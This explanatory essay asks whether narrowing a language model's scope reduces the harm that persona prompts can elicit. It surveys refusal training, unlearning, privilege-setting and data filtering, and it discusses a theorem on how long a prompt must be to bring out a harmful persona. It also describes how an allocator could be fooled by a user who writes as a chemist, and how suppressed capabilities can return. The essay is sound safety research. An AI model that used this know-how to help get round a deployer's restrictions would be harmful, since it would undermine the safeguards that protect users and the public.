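# Whether narrowing a language model's scope reduces the harm that persona prompts can elicit

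## Persona prompts and the ways to narrow a model

A persona prompt tells a language model to answer as a given character or role. Users can write one, and so can the deployer (the company or person who puts the model to work). Most are harmless, and many are useful. A school, for example, may want answers in the voice of a patient tutor. But some draw out harmful answers that the model would not give by default. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) summarizes early measurements as showing that negative personas can raise toxic output significantly, while positive ones protect only a little.

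Many deployed models have a single job. A bank's support assistant has to explain fees and block lost cards, but the model behind it can usually also write poems, debug code and discuss chemistry. A deployment's scope is the set of tasks it should perform. A deployer can leave the general model as it is and surround it with instructions and filters, or someone can narrow the model by changing the model itself to confine it to that scope. The question is whether persona prompts can elicit less harm from a narrowed model than from a general model with a standing instruction.

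### Training in stages

A language model is a network of simple computing units. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection between units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers produce these weights. They first collect and clean a very large body of text, and can remove duplicates, private data and documents that contain dangerous knowledge. Then, in pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model.

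A language model is pretrained to predict how a document continues. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this simple task produces such varied abilities. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a network needs some equivalent of long multiplication. To continue a story about two office rivals, it needs some model of what each of them wants. The paper calls the characters that a network can simulate in this way personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more tightly, as the set of traits, values and style that persists across one speaker's documents, even if the speaker writes formally at work and casually to friends.

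A base model continues text, which makes it only a rudimentary assistant. In post-training, developers train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting its weights to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests largely during post-training.

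Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects one character from the model's repertoire and refines it, though they are unsure how complete that account is. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) similarly holds that a model gains the ability to play characters from predicting text, and that post-training produces the Assistant. The whole dispute depends on a point that Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) add in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, which is that post-training makes the Assistant the default but does not erase the alternatives from the weights.

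### System prompts and persona prompts

A system prompt contains the deployer's standing instructions, which the software places before the user's messages. It does not change the model's weights. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, gives a one-line example: "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python."

*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of how system prompts alter a model's computation, uses 20 test instructions. One of them, a persona prompt, casts the model as a Shakespearean actor who must reply in iambic pentameter. If asked why the tide comes in, the model should give mostly the same physics in a completely different style.

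The terms "system prompt" and "persona prompt" overlap. A system prompt is defined by who wrote it and where it appears, and a persona prompt by its content, so the Python line is arguably both. The two can also conflict, as when a bank's system prompt limits the assistant to banking and a customer asks it to answer as a pirate. Personas can affect more than tone. Li and colleagues treat a persona as a consistent set of tendencies across answers, which can alter judgement, confidence, recommendations and refusals.

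### From instructions to purpose-built models

Ways to restrict a deployed model can be roughly ordered by how deeply they alter it. This depth determines what remains in the weights, but deeper methods are not necessarily more effective.

The shallowest way to narrow a model is with a system prompt. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) uses one that restricts a model to sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) and tells it to answer "I cannot answer that" to everything else. The model keeps all its capabilities, because the prompt only adds text to the input, and the user can add text too.

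An outside filter is a separate component that checks a model's inputs or outputs. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a gate that rejects or reroutes requests from outside the domain and can be built from in-domain examples alone. Such a gate can turn away legitimate users or let out-of-scope requests through. Yunis and colleagues tested a similar method, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a frozen model and decides whether to accept the request. In *No More, No Less* (2026), Rauba, Seputis and colleagues object that an output filter acts only after the full computation has run, so a user who samples repeatedly may still reach the capability. Filters, like system prompts, leave the model's weights unchanged, and neither counts as narrowing.

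Fine-tuning a model to refuse out-of-scope requests counts as narrowing it, because it changes the weights. Yunis and colleagues' standard training set contained 2,048 in-scope prompts with proper answers and 2,048 out-of-scope prompts, each with the same stock refusal. They compared the internal representations of one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, before and after training. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the representations only towards the end of the prompt. Circuit Breakers, a method that pushes the representations of unwanted requests away from their original direction, changed them along the whole prompt, though much less for kinds of request absent from training. This suggests that ordinary refusal training leaves most of the underlying knowledge intact, but the comparison did not test what the model could still state.

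Unlearning aims deeper. It changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. How far a given method gets is another matter, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels:

- **Behavioural suppression:** the model no longer produces the material under standard prompts, but the knowledge may persist in the weights and adversarial prompts may recover it.
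- **Weakened representation:** the material has less influence inside the model, without being wholly gone.
- **True forgetting:** the model behaves like one that developers trained from scratch without the material.

The survey places most methods that use gradients, as ordinary training does, on the lowest level. "Unlearned" therefore describes what a method was meant to do, and the weights of an unlearned model may still hold nearly all of the target or nearly none of it.

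Another approach switches off part of the model's capacity while it runs. Rauba and colleagues borrow the security rule of least privilege, by which each part of a system gets only the access that its task needs. Much of a language model's work is multiplication by large matrices. They rewrite such a matrix $W$ as an ordered sum of simple pieces and let the deployer choose how many of them to use:

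$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} b_i a_i^{\top}$$

Each product $b_i a_i^{\top}$ is one piece, and $g$ is the privilege setting. The model runs in full at the highest setting. Lower settings remove the later pieces and the computations that depend on them, and some further training keeps the model usable at these settings. Rauba and colleagues found settings for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, that lowered accuracy in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, with little damage to other subjects. The change is reversible because the full weights remain on the deployer's machine. Rauba and colleagues warn that adaptive prompting or further training may bring suppressed capabilities back.

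An unwanted capability can be removed more cleanly if it is stored in one part of the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add modules during pretraining and steer particular kinds of material into them. They report that removing a module then approximates a model that never saw that material, for models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts something similar on existing "mixture-of-experts" models, in which a router sends each fragment of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Training on hazardous text updates only a designated group of experts. Training on general text updates only the others, with the designated group blocked, so the hazardous knowledge already in the other experts is no longer reinforced and decays. Disabling a module in such designs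 leaves it in the deployer's copy of the weights, unlike deleting it before the model is released.

Data filtering removes chosen material from the text before the model trains on it. The model never learns from the removed documents, but it still learns from whatever the filter missed and whatever it can piece together from harmless sources. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) shows how hard it is to choose what to remove. To remove biology, its weak filter drops only the articles classified as biology, while its strict filter also drops medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. A stricter filter removes dangerous content that a weaker one would miss, but it also discards more useful text.

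The narrowest option is a small model built for one task. Yunis and colleagues note that developers can fix a model's purpose at pretraining if the field has enough text, and cite SciBERT, a model for scientific text. Distillation, which trains a small student model on the outputs of a larger teacher, takes fewer resources. Such a model can lack knowledge of whole subjects. But it still has to handle ordinary language, and ordinary text contains many rude and dishonest people.

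These methods also differ in whether the developer must list in advance what to keep or what to remove. Training a model only on banking documents keeps what the job needs, while unlearning a list of pathogens removes what is unwanted. Data filtering can do either. Refusal training aims to limit the model to its job, but it still requires examples of requests to reject, and it works less well if those examples cover too narrow a range.

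Keeping only the wanted abilities means nobody needs to foresee each harm, but the model loses every other use it might have had. Removing unwanted abilities preserves more of the model's usefulness, but the removal has to reach beyond the examples supplied. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) reserves the word "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour or concept, because in practice nobody can write down every instance. It uses "untraining" for removing only the influence of the given examples.

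### Knowledge, skills and tendencies

A developer can keep or remove a model's knowledge, skills or tendencies. Knowledge is the facts a model can output, such as the boiling point of a solvent. Skills are the tasks it can perform, such as finding the fault in a program, and they can't be reduced to a list of facts. Tendencies are how it tends to behave, such as whether it flatters the user or expresses uncertainty. A persona prompt acts first on tendencies. It can change whether and how the model uses the chemistry knowledge already in its weights, but it doesn't add to that knowledge.

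Li and colleagues instructed Llama-3.1-8B to be impolite, then applied several unlearning methods to its rude answers. After 30 training steps with one method, NPO, a measure of how much of the original answers could be recovered fell from 0.219 to 0.042. But the score for suppression of the persona, which runs from 0 to 100, rose only from 5.3 to 8.5. The model had lost particular rude replies, but it still tended to be rude and produced others. Longer training with NPO raised the score to 49.

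The team's own method, PACE, targets the tendency by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that separates rude from polite answers to the same questions, then training the model away from it. PACE scored 100 on new questions and newly worded instructions, while the model's average on general tests fell from about 69 to 64. It was less robust for other personas. When an attacking model rewrote the prompt up to five times, suppression of the flattering persona fell from 99.5 to 75.5. These results are direct evidence about persona prompts on altered models, but PACE removed a persona rather than confining the model to a job.

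### Two readings of the question

"Reducing the harm" can mean reducing either the total harm under a persona prompt or the persona effect. Total harm is the share of requests that get a harmful answer while the persona is in force. The persona effect is that share minus the share of the same requests that get a harmful answer without the persona.

Suppose a general model gives harmful answers to 2% of a set of test requests, and to 30% once a persona prompt is added. A narrowed model goes from 1% to 10% on the same set. Narrowing helps on both readings, because total harm under the persona falls by 20 points and the persona effect falls from 28 points to 9.

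Now suppose, again with invented figures, a set of borderline requests on which the general model starts with a higher rate of harmful answers, 20% without the persona and 45% with it. Unlearning removes the knowledge behind 15 of the first 20 points. The 25 points that the persona adds are insults and threats, which need no special knowledge, so unlearning does not reduce them. The narrowed model gives harmful answers to 5% of the requests without the persona and 30% with it.

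| Invented case | Model | Without persona | With persona | Persona effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | General | 2% | 30% | 28 points |
| First | Narrowed | 1% | 10% | 9 points |
| Second | General | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Second | Narrowed | 5% | 30% | 25 points |

In the second case, total harm falls by 15 points but the persona effect stays the same, because narrowing lowers the harm rate by 15 points even without a persona prompt. The effect shrinks only if narrowing lowers the rate with the persona more than the rate without it. A smaller effect can also accompany more harm. A model with a harm rate of 12% without the persona and 32% with it has a persona effect of 20 points, which is smaller than that of the general model in the first case, but it is more harmful than that model under both conditions.

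A deployer deciding what to release will mostly care about the total harm. The persona effect shows whether narrowing makes personas in particular less effective at eliciting harm. Measuring both requires four rates, from testing two models on the same requests with and without the persona. If a study lacks one of these rates, readers can only infer the persona effect.

The rates also need a check that the narrowed model still works. In the 30-step test by Li and colleagues, the models' output collapsed under two unlearning methods, and the judge could assess only 19 and 3 of the 250 answers. The methods still received seemingly good scores of 73.7 and 75.0 for suppressing the impolite persona.

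## The view that narrower models leave less to elicit

The case for narrowing starts from the principle of least privilege in computer security, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. A program that prints payslips, for example, has to read the payroll file but doesn't have to change it. A program with few privileges does less damage when it goes wrong and offers fewer openings for unintended uses. If somebody does misuse a privilege, investigators also have fewer programs to check. Levchenko (2017) reprinted the passage in *Principles* for a university security course.

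Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The designers of a large system will always overlook something. With this default, the system refuses any legitimate use they forgot to permit, and someone soon complains. A system that instead allows whatever isn't forbidden would also allow any dangerous use they overlooked, possibly without anyone noticing.

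In December 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper made a similar argument about language models. Casper argued that in high-stakes settings, a model should have only the knowledge and abilities its application needs. Some applications are broad, so not every model has to be small or simple, but no application needs everything. The main attraction is protection against failures that nobody has foreseen. Developers can only train a model to refuse attacks they have thought of, but a model without the relevant ability is also safe from triggers hidden in its training data and misuses that people first think of after release.

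The argument applies well to persona prompts because nobody can list all the characters a user might ask for. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent has to withhold the method in every role it plays. If a bank's assistant lacks that information, a user can still have it play a rogue chemist, perhaps convincingly, but the chemistry will be wrong.

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a more recent and more general version of this view. They distinguish capability control, which sets hard limits on what a system may do, from alignment, which trains a model to follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, because an explanation that is appropriate in a classroom may be dangerous elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. A hard limit, such as a ban on detailed instructions for making a pathogen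 more lethal, would apply in every context. The paper doesn't specifically discuss personas, but a persona prompt also changes the context, so the same reasoning applies. However, Siddiqui and colleagues count filters and system prompts among the means of control and consider no single layer sufficient, so they support narrowing as one defence among several.

### What has to be true

The argument depends on the claims that a prompt can draw only on what the weights support, that a deployment needs only a small part of that, and that developers can remove the rest without unacceptable drawbacks.

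Rauba and colleagues offer a simple calculation that bears on what a prompt can draw out. Let $p$ be the probability that one answer to a given prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. If a user asks for $n$ independent answers, the probability of seeing the behaviour at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about 9.5%. If a persona prompt raises $p$ to 1%, that chance rises to about 63%. Refusal training and system prompts can make $p$ small, but more attempts or a better prompt can make up for that. If $p$ is zero, no number of attempts will succeed. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice "zero" has to mean a chance no better than guessing a long recipe at random.

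A prompt can supply information as well as draw on what the model's weights contain. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a large model may rebuild removed knowledge by combining harmless facts, including facts that the user supplies. A user could, for example, paste in three papers on virology. But a typical persona prompt supplies a role and a manner of speaking, with little or no technical content, so this concern applies less to personas than to a well-informed attacker.

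Most deployments probably need only a fraction of what their models know. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best models for coding and mathematics also know about Roman history, home cooking and medical diagnosis. A coding assistant will never use most of this. The paper suggests that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities and may be easier for people to understand and verify.

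But a model may have to learn broadly to do something narrow well. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial puzzle, in which a small network had to say whether the number of ones among 16 particular bits was odd or even. When they trained 40 networks on this puzzle alone, none learned it within two billion examples. When they added four easier puzzles, each about a different 4 of the same 16 bits, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one. The easier puzzles are steps towards the hard one, since a network can combine their answers to solve it.

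This is a problem for training a narrow model from scratch on narrow data. It is less of a problem for narrowing itself, because the broad training here consisted of component skills that the finished network would use anyway. The result doesn't show that a good coding model must retain medical knowledge. Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars work without training on a broad corpus of text.

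Their findings on removal are more troubling for the view. They trained networks on two unrelated families of puzzles, then deleted neurons (the network's computing units), starting with those that mattered least to the family they wanted to keep. If each skill had its own neurons, this would have removed the other skill cleanly, but often it didn't. Even after they had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little further training could often restore some of the unwanted one. The amount of overlap between the skills varied with each network's random starting values.

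A change in training helped. Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on the wanted puzzle while adding a penalty on its weights:

$$R(\theta)=\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i \in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a single weight and each group $g$ contains the weights attached to one neuron. Two weights of size 1 add $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4, to the penalty if they belong to the same neuron, and 2 if they belong to different neurons. The penalty therefore favours concentrating a skill in few neurons and leaving the others unused. After this training, the researchers could delete more of the network, and the unwanted skill was robustly removed. In experiments on handwritten digits and language models, they tentatively found that methods based on pruning (deleting parts of a network) produced better small, narrow models than distillation or training from scratch.

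So a method designed for removal can work in toy networks with tolerable losses. Real subjects may overlap more. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of virology, which vaccine developers need and which could also help someone make a pathogen. A bank's assistant can lose all its knowledge of virology, but an assistant for vaccine research needs some of it, so narrowing the model protects much less in that deployment.

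### Tests for a scoped model

Casper set out tests that a scoped model should pass, using knowledge relevant to bioterrorism as the example. The model should fail an exam on making new pathogens, even one written in a language with little training text. It should still fail under jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), after a small amount of fine-tuning, and when given relevant research papers. Researchers should also be unable to extract the knowledge by examining the model's internal activity. The model should still be a helpful general assistant and pass a school biology exam.

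The most important test here is whether a scoped model is safer than the same model merely told to behave as if it had been scoped, for instance by pretending not to know anything useful to a bioterrorist. Casper expected this test to be easy to pass. But a method that fails it has no advantage over a system prompt, which costs almost nothing and leaves the model's other abilities intact.

Yunis and colleagues ran a version of this comparison for out-of-scope requests. With several classification and writing tasks in scope, models given only a system prompt rejected 42% of requests of kinds not seen in training. Models trained with Circuit Breakers, which redirects the internal representations of unwanted requests, rejected 79%. Training clearly produced more refusals than the instruction, but the test did not show whether the models had lost the ability to answer, and it did not measure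 harmful output under a persona.

A persona version of the test would give both models the same harmful requests, with and without the persona. It would also have to check whether the answers were correct, because a narrowed model playing the rogue chemist may produce a confident but useless recipe, and a judge that scores only tone and willingness would count this as harm.

### Privilege as reachable computation

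Applying least privilege to a language model requires a new definition of privilege. On a shared computer, a privilege is a permission, such as permission to read a particular file, but a language model does not keep its knowledge of chemistry in a separate file. Rauba and colleagues therefore define privilege as the computation that the model can reach while it produces an answer. Lowering the privilege makes some of that computation unreachable, whereas a refusal leaves it reachable but unused.

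Their design has three layers. Signals are the information the system has about a request, such as its text or the user's role or location. An allocator is a rule that turns these signals into a privilege setting, and an enforcer applies that setting inside the model. For example, a hospital could use the same weights for its pharmacists and its website visitors, but give the pharmacists a high setting and the visitors a low one.

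The enforcer uses the ordered sum from the previous section and keeps only its first $g$ pieces, where $g$ is the privilege setting. A two-by-two matrix is enough to show what a cut does. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

At the full setting, $g=2$, the input $(2,5)$ gives the output $(6,5)$. At $g=1$, only the first piece remains, and the same input gives $(6,0)$. The second number of the output is now zero for every input, so no prompt could recover it from this matrix. Each higher setting keeps everything the lower ones could reach. The enforcer removes some computations at lower settings, whereas an instruction leaves them all in place and relies on the model to follow it.

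A real model has many such matrices, and information that one blocks may get through another. The order of the pieces also doesn't show how dangerous they are. In the example, the cut removed the smaller piece because it was smaller. Rauba and colleagues say they don't expect one setting to correspond to one capability, and that experiments have to determine which cuts suppress which subject.

Simply cutting the matrices of a finished model badly damages its predictions, so they trained the adjustable version on general text, optimising it at each step for both the full setting and a randomly chosen lower one. They then reduced individual matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B and measured the effect on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. Many cuts had a negligible effect, while a few hurt particular subjects. A search procedure combined up to nine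 of these cuts, favouring combinations that lowered accuracy in the target subjects and heavily penalising any loss of more than one percentage point in a subject they wanted to keep. The search produced the settings that suppressed chemistry, or chemistry and biology together.

The result shows that selective suppression is possible, but only in a very small model, with about half a billion parameters. A lower score on exam questions also does not show that the model is unable to help with a weapon, and the suppressed abilities may return.

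Another experiment by Rauba and colleagues compared cutting a model's matrices with giving it an instruction. They trained Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to judge whether strings of brackets were balanced. When they told it to refuse and write a poem instead, its accuracy fell almost to chance. But a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, could still recover the right answers nearly as well as the model had originally given them. The instruction had hidden the answer without stopping the model from computing it. When they cut the matrices to 64 pieces or fewer, the probe's accuracy also fell nearly to chance.

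This is good evidence that a deep cut can have an effect that an instruction does not. However, the experiment covered one toy skill, and at those settings the model could no longer do the task under any prompt. The experiment did not show that a model could lose one skill this thoroughly and keep the rest. The probe was also the simplest kind and examined only the last layer, so a stronger method might have found more.

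### Who sets the privilege

The system can fail even with a perfect enforcer if the allocator grants too much. In Rauba and colleagues' experiments, the allocator used only the prompt, although the framework allows for other signals. This is a particular weakness against persona prompts, because an allocator that unlocks chemistry for chemists has to identify them from the prompt, and any user can write as one. The allocator would then unlock chemistry for that user, and the model would answer with its full knowledge of the subject. Rauba and colleagues did not test personas, so this is an inference from the design.

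Some of their allocators have another problem. They start at the lowest setting and measure the model's uncertainty, defined as one minus the probability of its most likely answer. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the allocator raises the setting and tries again. This works well for saving privilege on easy questions. On a task of deciding whether one string contains another, Qwen2.5-0.5B kept about 90% of its full accuracy while using 20% of the full privilege on average. But if a model's low settings suppress chemistry, a chemistry question would leave it uncertain, just as a hard question does. The allocator would then raise the setting and restore the chemistry, even if the user had not prompted with a persona.

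Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary of computer security terms defines "authenticate" as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that proves the holder's right to an object. Anyone can type a persona prompt, so privileges should depend on something the user can't write into the prompt, such as a verified login, or the deployer should fix a ceiling for the whole deployment. A bank, for example, could set its assistant's ceiling once and let the allocator adjust privileges only below it. Rauba and colleagues claim that repeated questions can't recover a suppressed ability, provided that the system doesn't raise the privilege. A fixed ceiling meets that condition, but it gives up much of the flexibility that distinguishes their scheme from an ordinary narrowed model.

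Least privilege can also apply to the tools a model may use, which is a separate way of restraining it from outside.

### The limits of "nothing else"

Casper's phrase "nothing more" sets a strict standard, and a theorem suggests that such standards can't be met exactly. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych et al., 2024) studied a different setting, in which a user wants a service to perform one task on private data, such as deciding whether the person in a photograph is smiling. The user's device sends features computed from the photograph instead of the photograph itself. These features are meant to allow the intended task and reveal nothing else.

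Some leakage is unavoidable, because the answer itself is informative. If people in a dataset who smile are more often women, then learning that someone is smiling says something about their sex. Stadler and colleagues call this fundamental leakage and don't count it against the features. They ask only how much more the features reveal. Let $Y$ be the answer to the task and take any other attribute, such as the person's age group. Let $q_0$ be the chance that the best possible guess at this attribute is right when the guesser knows only $Y$, and $q_1$ the chance when the guesser also has the features. The features satisfy least privilege at level $\gamma$ if, for every such attribute,

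$$q_1 \le 2^{\gamma} q_0$$

At $\gamma=0$, the features add nothing to what the answer already gives away. By the theorem, the usefulness of the features can't exceed $\gamma$. One measure of usefulness is how much the features improve guesses at $Y$, on the same logarithmic scale. Suppose half the people in the photographs are smiling, so a blind guess is right 50% of the time, and the features raise this to 90%, an improvement by a factor of 1.8. Then there must be some other attribute that an observer can guess at least 1.8 times as well with the features as from the answer alone.

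The proof assumes that every answer has some chance of being correct for every input, which is reasonable for matters of judgement such as whether a face is smiling. If the input determines the answer, the device can send only the answer, and the limit no longer applies.

Experiments on 13,143 face photographs were consistent with the theorem. For each of 12 tasks, the features a network produced helped to infer at least one other attribute more than they helped with the task. For instance, features from a network trained to recognise smiles helped to reveal whether a person was white. Stadler and colleagues then trained networks to hide whichever attribute leaked most. That attribute leaked less, but another always exceeded the limit.

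These results apply to language models only by analogy, because they concern what features reveal about a user's data, whereas narrowing concerns what a model can do. The theorem also implies only that something extra must leak, which may be harmless or of no interest to anyone. Similarly, a banking model might keep an ability it doesn't need but that does no harm, such as rhyming. Still, the analogy counts against the strongest form of the argument, that narrowing protects against every unforeseen misuse. Hiding one named attribute worked in the experiments, and removing one named body of knowledge may work too, but guaranteeing the absence of everything unnamed is much harder. Fundamental leakage also has a rough counterpart in jobs like vaccine research, where the task itself requires dangerous knowledge.

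Defenders of narrowing can accept all this and aim lower. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that making elicitation harder is worthwhile, in reply to the objection that removal is futile because knowledge in large models is too diffuse to cut out cleanly. An attacker with the weights, the training data and unlimited resources may still succeed, but most attackers have much less. A persona prompt is about the easiest attack there is, since it requires only a text box and a sentence or two. Even very imperfect removal could therefore defeat it, as long as ordinary text doesn't bring the knowledge back. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning often leaves traces that can re-emerge, so experiments are needed to show whether a given method meets even this lower standard.

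## The view that harmful roles survive narrowing

Critics of narrowing argue that it leaves a model able to play harmful roles. On their view, a model learns from human text to imitate many kinds of people, and later training changes only which of them it imitates by default. A bank's assistant fine-tuned to refuse everything but banking would therefore still be able to play a rogue chemist, and a user would only have to find the right prompt. Nearly all the evidence for this view comes from general models and toy networks, so applying it to narrowed models is an inference.

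### Characters learned from text

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives an influential account of how a chatbot takes on a role. To turn a base model into a chatbot, a developer can put a preamble before the conversation that describes a helpful assistant. The most likely continuation is then what such an assistant would say. But the preamble is short, and every later message adds to the description or overrides it. A user can therefore steer the chatbot, sometimes by accident, into a role its designers never intended. The model learns these roles from the novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in its training text.

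Unlike an actor, the model doesn't settle on a part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object and only gives answers that fit the earlier ones. If a user asks the chatbot to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. In the same way, the start of a conversation is compatible with many characters, and each new sentence rules some of them out. A threat or an insult from a chatbot therefore shows only that the training text supports an unpleasant character among many others, not that this character is the chatbot's true self.

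Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. Marks and colleagues extend the idea to finished assistants and discuss a strict version in which fine-tuning works like evidence. A base model has, in effect, a range of hypotheses about who wrote the text it is reading. Training it to give a certain reply strengthens the hypotheses that predicted the reply and weakens the others. The weakened hypotheses remain, and a prompt can supply evidence for them. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong. In a shorter statement, the *persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is confident that the general account captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it will hold as post-training grows longer.

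*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that these characters form early and last. The researchers studied saved copies of the model OLMo-3-7B from 17 points in its pretraining. At each point, they compared what the model wrote in and out of a character to find a direction in its internal activity for a trait such as evil. They then added this direction to a model's activity while it wrote and measured how much more of the trait appeared. Usable directions first appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early in pretraining still worked on the finished assistant, though post-training weakened their effect.

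The result was less clear for a second model, Apertus-8B. "Evil" directions taken from the model before it had been pretrained on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text) had almost no effect on the finished assistant, though those for rudeness and flattery mostly still worked. The experiment shows that much of the internal basis for these traits survives post-training. But adding a direction to a model's internal activity is a stronger intervention than typing a persona prompt, so the experiment does not show that users can elicit the traits by prompting.

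### The mixture theorem

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this picture into a theorem. They treat a model as a probability distribution over text and split it into a harmful component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

$$P = a\,P_- + (1-a)\,P_+$$

The weight $a$ is the harmful component's share before anyone has entered a prompt. Every sentence also has a score for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. The theorem has three conditions:

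- The weight $a$ is greater than zero.
- Text from the harmful component keeps giving it away. However much of that text has gone before, the logarithm of the ratio between the next sentence's probability under $P_-$ and under $P_+$ is on average more than some positive number $\beta$.
- The harmful component behaves badly after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$.

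If all three hold, then for any small positive $\varepsilon$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

$$n=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{a}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

The proof depends on Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. A sentence that the harmful component would readily produce, and the well-behaved one hardly ever, is evidence that the harmful component is writing. In a simplified version, each such sentence multiplies the odds by exactly $e^{\beta}$, so after $n$ sentences they are

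$$\frac{a}{1-a}\times e^{\beta n}$$

With $\beta=1$, each sentence multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7. The harmful component's share then grows as follows:

| Sentences in the prompt | Share if $a$ = 0.0001 | Share if $a$ = 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.00015% |
| 9 | 45% | 0.008% |
| 10 | 69% | 0.02% |
| 15 | 99.7% | 3.2% |
| 18 | almost 100% | 40% |
| 19 | almost 100% | 64% |

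The more common role reaches one half after about 9 sentences and the rarer one after about 18. Making the role ten thousand times rarer has only doubled the length of the prompt. Another reduction of the same size would add another 9 sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of the weight. Only a weight of exactly zero blocks the role completely, since zero stays zero however often one multiplies it. (The theorem's own formula gives somewhat longer prompts, about 13 and 22 sentences for $\varepsilon=0.1$, because it requires the harmful component to dominate almost entirely.)

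If fine-tuning a model to stay within its scope only lowers $a$, the user needs a longer prompt. A system prompt has a similar effect. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the user prompt length sufficient to overcome a system prompt grows in proportion to the system prompt's length. Generating several answers and keeping the best-behaved one helps even less. With $\beta=1$, choosing the best of 100 answers adds fewer than 5 sentences to the bound. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies also count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user has to write more in total than in a single prompt.

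On this analysis, narrowing a model by training and restraining it with an instruction differ in degree. A deployer could still get some protection by limiting prompt length. In the simplified example, a limit of five sentences would keep the more common role's share below 2%. The protection in practice depends on the true value of $\beta$, which may be far above 1.

### Fine-tuning as a thin layer

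The theorem does not determine what training does to $a$. Fine-tuning against a behaviour could delete it, or leave it in place and add something on top of it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They used small networks whose abilities they had built in or taught from artificial grammars, so they knew what to look for.

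Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually kept a network's old ability and added to it, and they called the addition a wrapper. In one task, a network that could count one letter in a string had to learn to count another. If every string in the new training data had exactly three more b's than a's, the network could pass by counting the a's and adding three. Deleting a few weights or neurons could make the old behaviour return. A simple probe could still recover the answers that the original network would have given, and a little further training revived the old ability. The team found supporting evidence in language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. But these tests involved inspecting, altering or retraining the network, which someone typing a persona prompt can't do.

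Later research has looked for the same pattern in full-sized models. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews several such findings, including that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and that it depends on a small fraction of a model's neurons. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to measure how thin the layer is. The hypothesis in their title is that models learn nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly brings these to the surface. They define the complexity of a task, for a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough when it can use those weights:

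$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)=\min_{P}\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\,\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the required score and $P_\theta$ the program running with access to the model. The program can contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt. If a very short program makes a model good at translation, the weights must already contain most of what translation requires. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper limit. For models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs of at most 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some tasks.

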